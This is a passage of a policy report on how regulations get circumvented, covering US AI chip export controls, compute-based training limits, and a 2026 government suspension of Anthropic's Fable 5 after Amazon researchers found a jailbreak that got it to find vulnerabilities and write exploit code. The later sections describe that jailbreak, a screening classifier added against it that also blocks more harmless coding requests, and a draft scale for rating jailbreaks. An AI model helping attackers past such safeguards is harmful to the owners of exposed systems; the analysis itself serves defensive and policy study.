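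The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS would review license applications case by case, rather than presume denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the H200's closest competitor, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so this time officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing products.

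Another chip designed for China, like the H20, is unlikely to meet the conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the exporter must explain any change in specifications. Shipments of the chip to China also can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers, so a chip sold only in China would have a quota of zero.

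Approvals came faster than deliveries. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). By August, China was issuing its own import licenses, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China despite the approvals.

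Chinese companies could still rent American chips over the internet from data centers abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its latest rule, in force since November 19, as a way to stop them from using these rentals to get around the controls. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H200s would reach that limit.

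An operator might divide its chips among several sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts data centers that share resources and workloads as one system. Sites that operate separately could still each stay below the limit. This separation would hamper a large training run but matter less for inference, since different sites can answer different users. The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned customers. The day after it took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further chip restrictions were needed.

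### Can regulators write a better limit?

Adding more measures helps only if a chip that exceeds any one of them is restricted. In 2022 a chip was restricted only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by lowering whichever mattered less to its customers. Since 2023, as National Law Review notes, exceeding either the performance or the density threshold has been enough. The H20 was still valuable because of its memory bandwidth, which neither threshold measured. IFP proposed adding bandwidth as a measure, and BIS did use it in 2026, though to decide which chips deserved more lenient review. If regulators capped every quality that makes a chip useful for frontier AI, designers could still build to the limits, but the resulting chip would be weak, and redesign would become, in Stewart's terms, compliance instead of circumvention.

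Regulators can also update a limit faster. About 17 months passed between the first reports of the H20 and the halt to its sales. Updates don't recover chips already sold, and IFP estimates that developers have used recent generations for frontier training for about four years. Advance notice also gives buyers time to stockpile. Plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared in December 2024, and the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled a year's supply. BIS had refused to delay its 2022 rule by six months because it feared stockpiling. But moving quickly causes confusion, and companies complained that they had too little time to work out what the 2022 rule required.

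An order against a particular chip gives companies no fixed limit to design around. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 without devising a new formula, so Nvidia could not know in advance which design would pass. But an official who can block a chip with a letter can release it just as easily. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals. Case-by-case control therefore encourages companies to lobby officials rather than redesign their chips.

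Drug regulators have tried banning whole families of products, as Germany and China did with synthetic cannabinoids. Before 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration banned variants of the opioid fentanyl one at a time, and chemists kept altering the molecule. In February 2018 the agency temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in its most restrictive category, and Congress made the change permanent in 2025. The definition covers any compound that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, such as replacing one of the molecule's rings or adding certain groups of atoms, even if nobody has made the compound yet.

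New fentanyl variants became much rarer in the United States after it banned them as a class, although China's own class-wide ban in 2019 probably contributed. Some suppliers turned to nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the US ban doesn't cover. The ban could do little about deaths from ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell on the street and went on killing far more people than its variants. The ban also covers compounds that may be harmless or medically useful, and researchers objected that it would make these harder to study.

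IFP has suggested a similar rule for chips, which would restrict every data-center chip packaged with the kinds of high-bandwidth memory that BIS already restricts when sold separately. To avoid the rule, Nvidia would have to remove the memory that made the H20 good at inference, because slowing the processor, as it did with the H20, would not be enough. Like the fentanyl rule, this one would cover some products that pose little danger, including slow chips with fast memory.

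### Did the redesigned chips defeat the controls?

DeepSeek's success is the best evidence that chips redesigned to fit under the limit undermined the controls. The Chinese laboratory trained a model close to the frontier on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally under a rule meant to prevent such training. For training, the H800 resembled case (b) in the table near the beginning of this report, because the controls barely disadvantaged its users.

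H20 chips cost about $12,300 each, based on $16 billion for 1.3 million chips. A developer would need 6.7 of them to match the processing performance of one H100. They would cost about $82,000, roughly three times the usual price of an H100, and would need more electricity and networking equipment. The October 2023 rule therefore made training much more expensive for developers who relied on the H20, but did almost nothing to limit some kinds of inference.

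IFP argues more broadly that the controls reduced China's capability even though companies found ways around them. The H800 and H20 were both weaker overall than the chips on sale in America, and China could not make enough of its own to fill the gap. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were his company's problem and that money never was.

In December 2025 IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage could shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP campaigns for tighter controls, and its forecasts depend heavily on how much China buys and which number formats developers use. But even half the lower figure of 21 would imply a serious shortage in China.

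Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s, so its models can't show that the controls had no effect. Violations of the controls also complicate the comparison. Huawei obtained more than two million advanced processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, and smugglers have moved finished chips into China. A better numerical limit would not have stopped these violations, which call for better enforcement. On balance, the redesigned chips seem to have got around the 2022 test for training and the 2023 test for much inference, but the controls still left Chinese developers with less computing power than they wanted to buy.

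The shortage also gives China a reason to develop chips that no American formula covers. IFP expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy the H200, so IFP sees little to gain from relaxing the controls. As of December 2025, Huawei planned to produce a chip that could match the H200 no earlier than the last quarter of 2027.

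## Could smaller, more efficient models undo a limit on frontier training?

A compute threshold is a specification-based rule with a gap similar to that in the American limits on chip exports. It measures the computation used to train a model, but the harm depends on what the finished model can do. If developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation, a training run of a size that is safely under the limit this year might produce a dangerous model in a few years.

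A smaller model can change from a substitute into a workaround. It makes the limit easier to keep as long as it does most of what users want but can't do what the limit is meant to prevent. Once it gains that dangerous capability, it undermines the limit. At the most commonly quoted rate of progress, a strict limit might last four to six years before that happens, though some estimates imply less than two.

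### A trigger and a ban

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act allows changes to this threshold without giving a formula for them, and that regulators rely on the compute figures developers report. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it was revoked in January 2025.

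The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely.

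| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitored range, at 10²² FLOP, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned range, at 10²⁴.

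MIRI's proposed ban has a low threshold by current standards, 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained on redesigned Nvidia chips, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares MIRI's proposal with three others that specify a ban. One sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

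### More capability from the same compute

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. The term usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a training run that uses compute *C* after *t* years can match one that would have needed *C* × *gᵗ* with the starting methods.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, then after three years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would match a run of 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. That is well above the EU's trigger, even though the developer would have stayed within the limit.

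The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues use in their case for the agreement, comes from a study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. A month after Scher and colleagues published the draft, the same institute, MIRI, released a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgment was about 60-fold.

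Other estimates fall on both sides of these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

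| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed size and data | 1.6-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10²⁷ |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60-fold | 2 × 10²⁹ |

Over three years, the 60-fold rate compounds to a gain 8,000 times as large as the threefold rate does. Part of the spread comes from weak data. Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It explains that many of them rest on a handful of models, and that outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train those models. Developers also tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

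### Do small runs gain as much?

A cap would hold longer if new methods helped small training runs less than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

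Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI estimates from the study's results that the advantage is about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. So some of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from one invention, whose advantage increased as training runs grew.

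A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. But that figure doesn't transfer directly to the MIRI limit, because 10²⁴ FLOP is far more compute than any of these experiments used, and a run of that size already gets the transformer's full advantage. A cap would remove the *additional* gain from ever-larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise says that measured progress in the past would have been much smaller without growth in compute.

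A cap might also make new methods harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review that found the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But a cap makes efficiency more valuable, much as the Montreal Protocol made CFC substitutes worth inventing. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, worked around slow connections between their chips because they couldn't buy faster ones.

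Gundlach and colleagues left out training after the initial phase and ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI suspects is the larger source of recent gains. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. So a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that progress would stop.

### Learning from a stronger model

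Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher," so the student needs much less compute than the teacher did. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP could recover most of the ability of a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DistilBERT was much smaller than today's frontier models, so the ratio may not hold for them.

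The MIRI draft would count the student model's training toward the limit. It defines training as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so running the teacher model to produce the student's training data would apparently not count.

Distillation can't replace frontier training indefinitely, because the student model needs a teacher model to learn from. If nobody may train a stronger model, distillation can bring many models up to the level of the best existing one, but it can do little to take them further. A student might still overtake its teacher with the help of other methods, but the additional improvement would come from those methods. How far a developer can get with distillation also depends on the strongest model it can use, including any it has kept private.

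The fastest estimates might not hold if frontier training were frozen. MIRI measured how quickly cheaper models caught up with capabilities that others had already reached, in years when their developers had steadily better models to distill from. But distillation can't explain all of this progress, since Epoch AI says that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

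In 2026 the role of distillation in China's AI progress was in dispute. DeepSeek appeared to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute, and Epoch AI treats this as a question about software progress more broadly. A freeze on American frontier models would also slow Chinese developers if they depend mainly on distilling those models, but they could keep improving below the limit if they rely mainly on their own methods.

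### Running a model for longer

Inference scaling gets better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU threshold doesn't count this compute. The American threshold didn't either. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference while running. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute.

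Repeated attempts work best when the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognize a right answer. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. More attempts are useless if the model has no chance of solving the problem, and they help little if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

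Inference scaling also has a recurring cost. A developer pays for training once, but making 100 attempts at every question costs 100 times as much as making one. That would be far too expensive for a popular chatbot, though easily affordable for a laboratory that needs a single valuable result. Inference scaling is therefore a poor general substitute for training, but it could be a good workaround for a few important tasks, including AI research.

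Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then, so negotiators would have to reassess this.

### Harm that needs no frontier model

In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND paper, Puri (2026) examines harms that a frontier limit would not cover. Using test results for more than 5,000 downloadable models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on a set of six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. This means that people can run a model with a given capability on cheaper machines. It isn't another estimate of algorithmic progress, because a smaller model may be trained on more text and so doesn't necessarily take less compute to train.

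Puri then estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, using past cases to set their scale. Nearly all would run on consumer-grade hardware. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, but concedes that this is not fully proven.

A limit on frontier training isn't meant to stop these campaigns, so they aren't evidence that it has failed. But they show why regulators can't simply lower the limit until it covers every dangerous use. The ordinary business and academic jobs that Puri examined, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, needed more compute than the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop those jobs too.

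### Hidden chips

Some developers might break the limit in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, studied how small a data center would have to be to escape detection by outsiders. A site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and the chance of finding them drops sharply.

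The summary *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the training run it must prevent needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure rests on one open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, while a government that hides a site might conceal a larger one. Developers could also spread training over many sites, which would make a rule about large clusters harder to enforce.

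At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, ten thousand H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 28 hours and perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost about $310 million, which is beyond most criminals but not most governments. Inspectors therefore can't enforce the MIRI limit by looking for data centers from outside, and would have to know where the chips are.

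Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. If inspectors watched the factories from the start, the number of hidden chips would fall as old ones wore out, but algorithmic progress would make each remaining chip more useful.

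### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes four developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to: chips spread too widely to track, training thresholds stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, so the paper is not an independent check on that agreement.

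Barnett considers some of these reversible. Governments could reduce the influence of AI companies or persuade a reluctant state to accept inspections. Recovering chips that have spread around the world would be difficult. Undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible, because a government can't remove researchers' knowledge of more efficient training methods the way it can close a CFC factory.

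A dangerous model would be just as hard to withdraw. Training it might require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. Even if its developer deleted it, the developer could not prove to other governments that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference on small clusters as well as training on large ones.

Barnett also warns that governments may not notice when they pass the point of no return, because nobody can say in advance which capability, or how many untracked chips, would take them past it. The paper recommends starting early with relatively light measures, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do. That advice is sensible if these measures really are light. Uncertainty about the deadline is a weaker argument for the full MIRI agreement, which would impose heavy burdens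 immediately.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. To cancel out threefold progress a year, the coalition would have to lower it from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² after three years. After a little more than four years, the threshold would reach 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. With tenfold progress a year, it would reach that level in two years.

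Each cut would outlaw training that was legal the year before, increasing the burden on users and giving them more reason to fight the limit. Enforcement would also become more intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and they chose 16 partly because a lower number looked even less feasible. Their draft allows the coalition's director to lower the threshold immediately for 30 days, but after that either the United States or China could veto the change. In Europe, some experts instead want to raise the EU's trigger to 10²⁶, according to Ansari's paper on hardware.

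The MIRI draft would address the source of efficiency gains by controlling or prohibiting research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant experts. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

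Restricting AI research would prevent some discoveries and put scientists who have done nothing wrong under state supervision, and it might not work. Scher and colleagues cite American controls on encryption as a precedent, but those controls mostly failed to keep encryption from motivated users and left weak standards behind. AI research would be easier to restrict in that testing a new training method can require expensive chips, which inspectors could monitor. But AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would make it harder to restrict.

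Tracking chips is the most practical of the three remedies, though it wouldn't slow algorithmic progress. Ideally, each chip would have a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would by then match one using 400 to 6,600 times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could fit older chips with controls within one or two years once the technology exists. Until then, inspectors would need access to data centers, which would risk exposing company and military secrets.

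### How long could a limit hold?

The table shows how long it would take for better methods to bring a dangerous model within reach of a lawful run at MIRI's limit, or of a year-long run on 10,000 hidden H100s. It assumes that such a model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available when the limit begins, that methods improve at a steady rate, and that the limit does not change. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would actually take, but two of the four proposals set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP.

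| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 15 years | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 3 months |

If the dangerous level is 10²⁶ instead, a lawful training run could reach its equivalent after 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after two years if it improves tenfold a year. The hidden cluster could start training immediately.

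Slowing research would delay the lawful route in the table more than a modest cut in the threshold would. If controls reduced progress from tenfold to threefold a year, the route would stay closed for about six years instead of three. If progress stayed at tenfold a year, making the threshold ten times stricter would add only one year.

With good chip tracking but no controls on research, three to six years seems a reasonable planning range for how long a limit at 10²⁴ would last. Effective research controls might extend that to a decade or more. Without good chip tracking, a determined government might defeat the limit within about a year. These estimates assume that nobody has a dangerous model when the limit begins, since a limit on training would not stop people from running an existing model.

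## What did users turn to when two frontier models were withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models off the market for 19 days. Limits on frontier training are still mostly proposals, so the episode is a rare example of what people do when they suddenly lose a frontier model. The users whose work researchers can trace mostly went back to the same company's previous model, and their measured output hardly changed.

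### The order and Anthropic's objection

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves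 the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls this the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

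Anthropic replied that other models could do the same. In its tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

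On that evidence, the order prevented almost none of the harm described in the Amazon report, because anyone could have repeated the demonstration with another model. But the tests come from Anthropic, which stood to gain from them, and they address only part of the concern. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A government that saw one of Fable 5's safeguards fail might reasonably fear a bigger failure that exposed those abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

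The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to some new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It calls these commitments, not conditions of Fable 5's return.

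Anthropic also let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. This arrangement was originally due to end on July 7, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic attributed the limit to a shortage of computing power and later extended the arrangement to July 19, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

### Most Fable 5 users went back to Opus 4.8

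The best evidence on individual users comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All of them had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Developers on GitHub propose a change to a project as a pull request, and someone with permission merges it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a label naming the model that helped.

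In those three days, 82.3% of the group's labelled pull requests listed Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% listed Fable 5 and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. The developers did not slow down, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day, labelled or not, before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

Hua also measured the share of labelled pull requests that developers merged within a week, using 8,908 Opus 4.8 users who never took up Fable 5 as a comparison group. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect might be zero and is unlikely to be large.

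Merging is a weak test of a model's value, though. In a sample, developers merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge shows only that the author thought the work was finished. The group had also merged about 93% of its requests before Fable 5 existed, which left little room to improve. Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model can already do. These averages wouldn't reveal whether a few people lost a model that could do something no other could.

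After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the group's labelled requests named it. This figure exaggerates the drop, because another 33.7% had a Claude label with no model name, most of them from one developer. Among requests that named a model, about 41% named Fable 5. The cap on subscribers' use and the June 30 release of another Claude model, Sonnet 5, may explain part of the remaining drop.

Hua's data can't identify developers who moved to a rival company. But Claude labels appeared on 6.7% of all the group's pull requests during the suspension, the same share as before Fable 5's release, so there is no sign of a mass departure from Claude.

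### A Chinese model arrives the next day

On June 13, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service a new model, GLM-5.2. On June 16 it released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the Saturday launch unusual and suggests that Z.ai was taking advantage of ill feeling toward Anthropic. The order may have hurried the launch, but it can't have prompted Z.ai to develop the model, because training one like it takes much longer than a day.

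Gateways pass customers' requests to many companies' models, so their traffic data can show movement between companies, though only in aggregate. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's daily traffic then grew about 50-fold from a very low base between June 16 and the end of the month.

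*Quantitative Analysis*, a blogger's study of OpenRouter, another gateway, gives weekly shares of the text that users sent to models. The table groups four Chinese developers in one row and two American developers in another. Its GLM-5.2 row appears to leave out Z.ai's older models.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
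| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Google and OpenAI | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

GLM-5.2 may have won most of its users from other cheap models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) concludes that it took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the figures fit the first explanation at least as well. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, while the other four Chinese developers lost 8.5 points between them. Anthropic's traffic was also higher in the last week of June (5.6 trillion tokens) than in the week before Fable 5's release (roughly 4.6 trillion).

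Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter before the order, and the wider shift to open-weight models had also begun by then. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models rose from 11% of traffic in April to 29% in June, mostly because of DeepSeek. They still accounted for less than 4% of spending in June. Anthropic accounted for 61%, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April.

### How close was GLM-5.2 to Fable 5?

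The table compares the two models with Opus 4.8. The scores come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Tom's Hardware and Hua, and the prices from LLM Reference and Willison.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 62.1% | 69.2% | 80.0% |
| Code Arena WebDev (building web pages) | 1,593 | Below 1,593 | 1,654 |
| AA-Briefcase (business documents) | 1,266 | 1,356 | 1,587 |
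| PostTrainBench (improving other AI models) | 34.3% | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| Price per million tokens of input | $1.40 | $5 | $10 |
| Price per million tokens of output | $4.40 | $25 | $50 |

The second and third tests use Elo ratings, as chess does. By the standard formula, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 about 59% of the time on web pages and 86% on business documents. GLM-5.2 was therefore nearly as good for web pages at about a tenth of the price, but clearly worse for business documents.

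Prices per token can overstate the saving, because GLM-5.2 uses more tokens per task. In one set of tests, it used about 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 16,000 for GPT-5.5. At $30 per million tokens, GPT-5.5's output costs about 48 cents a task, against 19 cents for GLM-5.2. That makes GPT-5.5 two and a half times as expensive per task, though nearly seven times as expensive per token.

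None of these scores measures the harm that worried the government. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code at detecting vulnerabilities in a test by the security firm Semgrep. People can run the model on their own machines without a classifier, and Z.ai can't recall downloaded copies. GLM-5.2 gave ordinary programmers a substitute, but attackers looking for vulnerabilities could use it as a workaround with fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

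### American firms try Chinese models

After Fable 5 came back, American businesses used it surprisingly little. The finance company Ramp tracks its customers' spending, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in Fable 5's first month back, the model made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison placed in the same class as Fable 5 by July 12, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance.

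Some firms were meanwhile building on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, August 2026). Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, which it had previously done with Claude. The legal technology firm Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported that it outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work.

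The suspension probably wasn't the main cause of the interest in open-weight models, which Nolan attributes to lower prices, the freedom to adapt them, and control over data. The share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering such models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, or about 0.27 percentage points a month. July's increase was 0.2 points, so growth did not speed up after the suspension. Kharazian's later update, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, put the share at 6.4% and noted that it overstates the use of open models, since the platforms sell closed ones too. First-time buyers in July were still choosing American companies.

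### Rating a jailbreak by what else is available

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Reviewers score four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
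- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon jailbreak would rate zero too.

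This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can use another, but it works badly for restricting a whole industry. If three companies sold models that could find the same dangerous flaw, a regulator who judged each model separately would find no capability gain, because the other two would still be on sale, and would leave all three alone. Removing all three might prevent a great deal of harm. Every new model also adds to what counts as "already available," and an open-weight release does so permanently.

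### One company restricted, its rivals mostly free

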